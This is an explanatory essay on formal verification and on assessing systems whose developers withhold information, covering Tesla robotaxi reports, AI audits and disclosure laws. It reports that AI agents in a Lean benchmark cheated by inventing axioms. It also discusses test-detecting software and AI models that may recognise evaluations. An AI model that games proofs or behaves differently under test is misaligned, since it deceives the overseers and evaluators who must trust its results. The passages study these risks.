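AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's programme thesis by its director, Ammann, cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit has more than twice as many lines as xv6, whose proof took two experts and many agents more than three months. Even if proofs come to take much less effort, the unproved share of all software will grow if the effort needed to write code falls further.

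Chip engineers have adopted AI too, but not throughout their work. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants use it beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into verification.

Faster verification would not be enough to prove a general-purpose model correct, because nobody has a complete specification of what counts as a good answer to every request. Engineers can prove narrower properties of the software around a model, for example that it can't send a payment without a human's approval.

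### Why it may be narrowing

AI agents can now produce both code and proofs, as they did for lean-zip. In another project, described in Lean's slides from June 2026, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify rules that keep programs in the Move language from misusing memory. The work ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, one of which took two days.

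The largest example is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines long, about ten times the length of the xv6 proof. But mathematicians had agreed on the statement to prove since 1859, and it fits in a sentence. Most software has no specification that is as short or as widely agreed on.

Benchmarks give a more systematic measure of how often AI can write verified code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82.2% of problems in Dafny, a language whose tools do much of the proving automatically, 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean. The test software showed the models the state of a Lean proof only five times per problem, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly, so the Lean figure probably understates the models' ability.

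Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Vero*. They built 43 Lean projects from real software, with 2,705 specifications in all, and gave agents 90 minutes to write and prove each project. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. On ten projects, every agent failed both this task and an easier one that supplied the code.

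An average project has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would complete such a project about once in 5,000 attempts. It completed 63% of the projects, so its failures must be concentrated in a few difficult ones. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications often depend on a shared invariant that the agent never discovered. Retrying each proof separately would not produce that invariant.

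To prevent cheating, the grader rejects any proof that relies on an axiom the agent invented. It classed 14% of the best agent's remaining failures as cheating. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove. These programs were correct, but a customer who cared about speed would need a specification that mentioned it.

These results no longer reflect the best models, since GPT-5.5 has had several successors. The evidence shows fairly clearly that proving small components with precise specifications is starting to take much less effort, but it does not show that the share of all deployed software with a proof is rising.

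### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, proposed using such proofs to control powerful AI systems. The approach needs a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI affects, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification within the model. A "gatekeeper" would allow only actions or controllers that pass this check.

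Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid and, in the model, halves the distance x between the grid's frequency and its target at every step. Define V = x². Each step multiplies V by a quarter, so V shrinks unless it is already zero. This proves, without any simulation, that the frequency approaches its target. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. For a real grid with a neural controller, such a function may be too complicated to write by hand, but researchers can train a second network to provide one. Checking the function is usually much easier than finding it.

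*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the related idea of turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof. Its example suggests that this will be difficult for some skills, since a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

The main objection is that correct behaviour in the physical world is hard to specify. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which reviews AI agents for robots and other physical systems, finds that small, stable requirements such as speed limits and geofences (boundaries a vehicle must not cross) are easier to specify than the intent of a new instruction. "Stay inside this boundary" can be written as a formula about coordinates, which is much harder to do for "tidy the room without breaking anything". Even a correct specification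 is not enough if the sensors or the model are wrong. For example, a drone can cross the real boundary while obeying its geofence if its position estimate is off by 20 metres.

Ammann's thesis includes a partial answer. While the system runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the model predicts, and a backup controller can take over. This works well if the system has a safe state that it can reach in time. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup also needs a model of the air and the aircraft. For the grid, a cautious model might allow for a wide range of demand and equipment failures, and the proof would cover all of them, but not a kind of failure that nobody had put in the model.

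ARIA's programme set out to demonstrate the approach on physical systems. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. But ARIA announced a change of direction in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools for modelling and proof, and later cancelled a second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity.

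ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of specifying the world. It had originally assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now considers that assumption false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement to require gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme stopped before fully testing the physical-world objection, so the change of course is little evidence of whether that objection is right.

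Dalrymple, once "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" by his own account, has since become an adviser to the programme. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he now favours a different approach to alignment. Tegmark's foundation is working with Lean's developers and the messaging service Signal to verify the service's protocol and Rust code. The project is ambitious and clearly valuable, but it concerns ordinary software, which has a much clearer specification than the behaviour of a powerful AI in the world.

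### What cheaper proof leaves to people

The xv6 project shows most clearly how the work changes. Agents wrote the proofs, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to inspect. But the two researchers planned the framework, helped design the abstractions, and gave the agents instructions that totaled about three times the length of their paper. When they set a goal they did not fully understand, agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to it.

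Near the end, the two researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete. The agent reported that their theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot. The proof was valid, but it didn't cover what happens to a user's files after a power cut. An earlier agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither of them had read in full.

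Proofs that take little effort to produce can also help with specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave an agent a rough specification that they expected to be unprovable, and learned from where the proof attempt failed. This method exposes contradictions and missing conditions, but it would not expose a specification that is consistent and provable yet describes the wrong behavior.

A good theorem about the whole system can also reduce how much people have to read. Part of the main xv6 theorem is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Hundreds of specifications for internal functions support this result, but a reader doesn't have to trust them, because an error in one can't make the final theorem false. The reader still has to check the theorem's statement and the hardware model. A kernel that never printed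 anything would also satisfy the statement, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds.

People also have to choose which parts of a system a proof will cover. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project. According to Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain did what its specification required, and the attacker had compromised the systems around those components. Further proofs about the audited code would not have prevented the theft.

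Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and some of those involve choices that can't be settled by proof. For example, a specification for an electricity grid has to include an acceptable probability of a blackout, and a hospital may want a much lower probability than a household that would have to pay for the extra reliability.

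## Assessing a system whose developer keeps information secret

An outsider can check a specification, an assumption or a test result only if the developer discloses it. Developers often have commercial, legal or security reasons to withhold them. The outsider then has to work out which claims can be supported by what has been disclosed.

### What each omission hides

| What the developer withholds | What an outsider can no longer determine |
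|---|---|
| Source code | Structural coverage, mutation score, and whether a proof applies to the product on sale |
| Training data | Whether a benchmark score reflects ability or memorised answers |
| Failed tests and abandoned versions | The pass rate, and how far luck explains the best result |
| Details of incidents | What caused each failure, how much harm it did, and whether several failures share a cause |
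| Miles driven, hours run or requests served | The failure rate |
| Dates of software updates | How much of the operating record belongs to the current version |

Twenty crashes in 200,000 miles is one every 10,000 miles, while twenty in 2 million miles is one every 100,000. A reader who knows only the number of crashes can't tell which rate applies. If the count rises to forty the next year, the cars may have become worse or there may be more of them.

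A supplier can mislead evaluators by hiding failed tests. If a program has a 37% chance of passing a reliability test and the supplier runs the test five times, there is a 90% chance that the program will pass at least once, and the supplier can publish only that result. Companies that publish only their best leaderboard entry benefit in the same way.

Outsiders can still assess a system when some kinds of information are withheld. For example, a buyer without the source code can run the program on inputs from their own business and estimate how often it fails, if they can recognise a wrong answer and the licence permits the test.

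### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Each report includes a written narrative, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the report confidential. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, for most of a year Tesla was the only operator of such systems that withheld every narrative. Waymo and the others supplied detailed accounts.

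Reuters reporter Shepardson wrote in June 2025 that Tesla also wanted to keep all its answers to NHTSA's questions about the Texas robotaxis from the public. NHTSA replied that federal law restricted what it could release. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that one investigation file had no public version of Tesla's response because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it.

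Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated 9 March, concerns data on eight reported crashes and does not specify whether any involved robotaxis. Tesla argued that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm by revealing what its software can do, which data its vehicles capture and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. In another letter, Tesla added that vehicle identification numbers could identify people, and asked for permanent confidentiality.

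These reasons are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Detailed sensor logs could well help a competitor, but a sentence about a truck driving into a stopped Tesla probably wouldn't. NHTSA can also black out an identification number and still publish the rest of a report.

In May 2026 Tesla refiled its reports without the redactions. The 17 narratives cover July 2025 to March 2026, and all of the crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor, a Tesla employee, in the car:

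| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The driving software hit a stationary object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |
| The Tesla punctured a tyre on uneven pavement and then touched a kerb | 1 |

Six of the eight Teslas in the first row were standing still. The objects in the second row were a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Two of the 17 crashes caused minor injuries.

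The narratives make an earlier estimate look less alarming. In February 2026, when the public record showed 14 crashes, Fortune (2026) reported Electrek's calculation that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla's own figure for human drivers. The narratives cover 15 crashes up to the end of January. In seven of them, the car hit an object while the software or a remote operator was driving, which is one such crash every 114,000 miles if Electrek's mileage was right. That mileage is uncertain because Electrek used paid miles, which may leave out driving between rides. This rate still isn't directly comparable with the human one, because human crash rates include collisions that somebody else caused, and few drivers report a scraped kerb.

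The narratives also exposed a type of failure that nobody could have inferred from the crash count. In both remote-operator crashes, the software got stuck, and an employee took over remotely and drove the car into something. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third, in which the operator hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a crash, which is inevitable because the reports contain only crashes. Three crashes would be a serious problem if remote operators had taken over 300 times but might not be if they had taken over 30,000 times, and Tesla doesn't disclose the number.

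All the narratives are Tesla's own accounts, but outsiders can at least compare each one with the other fields in the same report. According to the narrative for one June 2026 crash, the Tesla had stopped when an SUV reversed into it, but the field for the Tesla's movement reads "Backing".

### The senators' letter

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the statistics Tesla uses to promote Full Self-Driving (FSD). This is the driver-assistance system in the cars Tesla sells to the public, and a human has to supervise it. The letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, relies heavily on a Reuters investigation and criticises four choices:

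- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. The second category includes many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a collision, the crash counts for NHTSA but not for Tesla.
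- It relied on data that cars transmit automatically, so a crash that destroys the transmitter may never enter the count.

All four could make FSD look safer than it is. Tesla acknowledges in its description of the method that some limitations could skew the national average in either direction. It cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, which could make human drivers look safer than they are. A reader can identify such problems from a description of the method, but needs the underlying data to calculate how much each one affects the result.

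The senators also blamed the regulator, NHTSA, which doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how many miles those vehicles travel. NHTSA describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The senators want it to collect fleet sizes and mileage, and reports of near misses, traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles. They also want companies to hand over the data and method behind any public safety claim. They asked whether NHTSA had ever independently evaluated Tesla's claims, and requested an answer by 6 July.

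### What Tesla has disclosed since

Tesla published more about its robotaxis in the autumn. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, an account of Tesla's Robotaxi Safety Report, the robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles with no employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Tesla gave the mileage for each of six cities and reported that they had injured nobody, triggered no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

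At 95% confidence, a count of zero is compatible with a long-run average of up to 3.0. That limit is 67% below Tesla's estimate for human drivers for injury crashes, and 27% below it for airbag crashes. For pedestrians and cyclists, the limit is almost six times the human estimate, so a count of zero is far too little evidence to show an improvement.

But the calculation depends on Tesla's definitions. Tesla counts only people injured in collisions where the robotaxi made first contact. If the estimate for human drivers includes injuries from other collisions, the comparison favours Tesla.

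Outsiders also can't simply combine Tesla's mileage with NHTSA's crash reports. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's file. Dividing 43 by Tesla's 3.1 million miles would give the wrong rate, because the crashes include those with safety monitors on board, but the mileage excludes miles driven with monitors.

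Other announcements have been too vague to use. In July, Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported a claim that depends on what Tesla considers notable. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that included supervised driving. Tesla's public counter had risen by about 75,000 miles a day in the week after 18 October. At that pace the unsupervised total would have reached about 6.5 million by 2 December, so either the service grew quickly or the new figure includes other miles.

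Tesla still withholds narratives for its driver-assistance crashes. The Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in September. AutoGuide lists eight Cybercab crashes. Four occurred in the robotaxi service, at 5 mph or less and without injuries, and their narratives are public. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, and Tesla redacted all four narratives. These include both of the injury crashes and a 53 mph collision on a Philadelphia highway. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same problem for fatal crashes. A report that a system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash, and the redactions make it hard for the public to find out whether it did.

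The regulator can see more than the public can. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA opened an examination of the data Tesla used to certify that the car meets federal safety standards. American rules allow carmakers to certify their own cars. NHTSA sent 21 requests and, in one of them, asked how the car meets a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public reply was a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA requires the full answers under oath and can still judge them, but everyone else has to trust its judgement.

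### Volkswagen's test detector

Regulators can also be deceived even when they see everything a test produces. Volkswagen sold nearly half a million diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

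The official emissions test was a fixed, published sequence of speeds that a car drives on rollers, so programmers knew what pattern their software had to detect. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions on real roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it.

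They did this without any source code, but their measurements could not show why the cars behaved differently on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. Access to the code could have settled the question sooner. Yet in July 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency had opposed a copyright exemption for people who wanted to inspect car software, because it feared that owners would modify their engines and pollute more.

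Keeping the details of a test secret, or varying them, makes this kind of cheating harder. This also matters for AI models, which may learn to recognise an evaluation without anyone programming them to.

### Licences that forbid publishing results

Sometimes an outsider can run a test but isn't allowed to publish the result. In 1983 David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. As the story is usually told, Oracle responded by adding a term to its licence that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other vendors adopted similar terms, now called DeWitt clauses.

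Suppose a database is exactly as fast as its rival, and ten customers compare the two. Because measurements vary, five find it slightly faster and five find it slightly slower. If the vendor lets only the first five publish, readers will see five honestly run tests that all wrongly suggest the database is faster. Checking the quality of each published test would not reveal the error, because it comes from leaving out the other five.

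Courts and competitors have weakened some of these clauses. In 2003 a New York court barred the antivirus company Network Associates from using a term that forbade reviews and benchmark results without its consent. In 2021 Databricks, a data company, dropped its clause and allowed competitors to publish tests of its product if their licences gave others the same freedom.

### A court orders access to source code

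Secrecy can also prevent a defendant from challenging the evidence in a criminal trial. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyses samples that contain DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sample's data are if the suspect contributed to it than if they did not.

Corey Pickett, charged with murder in New Jersey, asked for TrueAllele's source code. The company offered an inspection on terms the defence considered unworkable, and the trial judge refused to order more. An appeals court reversed that ruling in *State v. Pickett* in February 2021. It ordered that defence experts be allowed to examine the code and related documents, under a protective order, before the trial court decided whether to admit the results.

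Prosecutors could cite studies in which TrueAllele had analysed samples with known contributors. Such studies can show whether the program tends to include actual contributors and exclude other people. But nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a mixed sample, so there is no test oracle for the number a jury would hear. Reading the code lets an expert check whether the program carries out the method its makers describe.

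Access to the source code doesn't make a system easy to assess. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and a reviewer who managed ten lines an hour would need eight and a half working years to read it all. Reviewers therefore have to choose the parts that matter most, and run the program as well as read its code. A protective order also limits what they can tell anyone outside the case, so the next defendant may have to make a separate request for the code.

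### Good reasons for secrecy

A developer may keep source code and model weights secret because they can be expensive to produce and a thief could copy them for almost nothing. Releasing details of how a safeguard failed before the developer has fixed it can help attackers. Training data and crash records may contain personal information. Test questions lose their value once they end up in a model's training data.

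*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public transparency alone can't establish justified trust in the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. That seems right, but each reason justifies withholding only some of the information. A company can publish how many attacks succeeded without printing the prompts. It can release a test's scoring method and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions secret. Self-driving mileage has some commercial value because it shows where a company is expanding, yet Waymo publishes it by city and Tesla now does too.

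Some reasons for secrecy are temporary. For example, a developer has much less reason to hide a weakness after fixing it on every machine. A request for permanent confidentiality should therefore need a better justification than a request for six months.

### What an assessor needs to see

For information that has to stay private, an outside assessor can examine it and publish a conclusion. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues compare what different kinds of access allow:

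| Access | What the assessor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the system and observe the outputs | Abilities that the assessor's prompts fail to bring out |
| White-box | Also examine and change the model's internals | How the developer trained it, and what its own tests found |
| "Outside-the-box" | Read training details, documentation and internal test results | Whether the documents match the system |

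White-box access gives assessors stronger ways to look for failures. They can calculate which small changes to an input would push a model most strongly towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing at prompts. They can also briefly retrain a copy to see whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability. If these methods find no failures, that is better evidence of safety than if prompting alone finds none, though it is still not a guarantee.

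A developer can let outsiders assess a system without giving away the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that assessors could work on site, on the developer's secure computers, or send their analyses through an interface that runs them and returns only the results. Other researchers can't easily repeat work done in these ways.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

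Level 1 corresponds to the best current auditing practice and is the recommended starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and relies less on company statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, so no audit available today can exclude the possibility that a developer has built a system to detect tests and behave differently during them, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

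They also want every audit report to state its assumptions and to expire when any of them stops being true. A conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it.

### How AI companies use outside assessors

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes its members' practices. Outside assessors can confirm the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold. They can also assess robustness by applying their own methods or trying to break the safeguards, or supplement the developer's internal tests with expertise or staff.

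A company could truthfully report that outside experts took part in its testing whether they helped write the questions, repeated the company's test, or used different methods, but the evidence would differ a great deal. A biologist who helps write the questions has not checked the company's conclusion. An assessor who repeats the test can find mistakes in how the company ran it, but will probably repeat any mistake in what it measures. Only an assessor who uses different methods is likely to find a danger that the original test could not detect.

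The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to be able to examine model internals, training processes and records of company decisions, and to interview staff, with the depth of access proportionate to the audit. The Forum represents the companies that assessors would examine, and Brundage's own institute promotes auditing, so both sides have an interest in the answer. They disagree largely about how far an assessor can trust what the developer chooses to provide. The minimum may be enough if the developer is honest and competent, but an assessor who sees only the minimum has little means of checking whether the developer is.

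### Who pays, who picks the tests and who may publish

Developers that give assessors access to private information usually do so through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

An assessor whose income depends on one developer has a reason to avoid offending it, especially if the developer can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Frontier Model Forum lists funding and rules for sharing findings among the unsolved problems.

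A developer that chooses the tests can choose ones it expects to pass. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors define the metrics and change the scope of the audit as problems emerge. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. The board, the executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

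The assessor's right to publish may matter most. If a developer can suppress an unfavourable report, the public record has the same defect as benchmark results under a DeWitt clause, however independent each assessor was. An easy remedy would be for the assessor to announce the audit and its scope before starting, so that people would at least notice if the report never appeared.

### What the law requires in December 2026

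No single rule covers all of these systems. NHTSA's reporting rules apply to cars, while newer laws cover developers of the most capable AI models:

| Law | When it applies | What developers must disclose | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A public safety framework and a report on each new model; critical incidents to the state within 15 days | Not required |
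| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A public safety framework; critical incidents to the state within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | A public summary of training content; technical documentation for regulators on request | No annual audit, but regulators can order an evaluation |

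The California and New York laws place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California also requires these developers to state how much they used outside evaluators, so a developer may use none as long as it says so.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This compromise is useful because readers can at least see which claims they cannot check.

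The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the law, and its value will depend on how much information the auditors can see.

The European rules rely more on the regulator. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

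None of these laws prescribes a particular metric or threshold, so a developer can choose a framework that is easy to comply with.

### What AI companies disclose

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on 100 items of information they could make public. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect changes to the items and companies covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

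A company can score high by disclosing a lot even if its model is unsafe. A low score means outsiders lack information they need to check the company's claims. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Outsiders who can't see the training data can't rule out that it included the benchmark questions. They also need usage figures to construct an operational profile or to turn a count of harmful answers into a rate.
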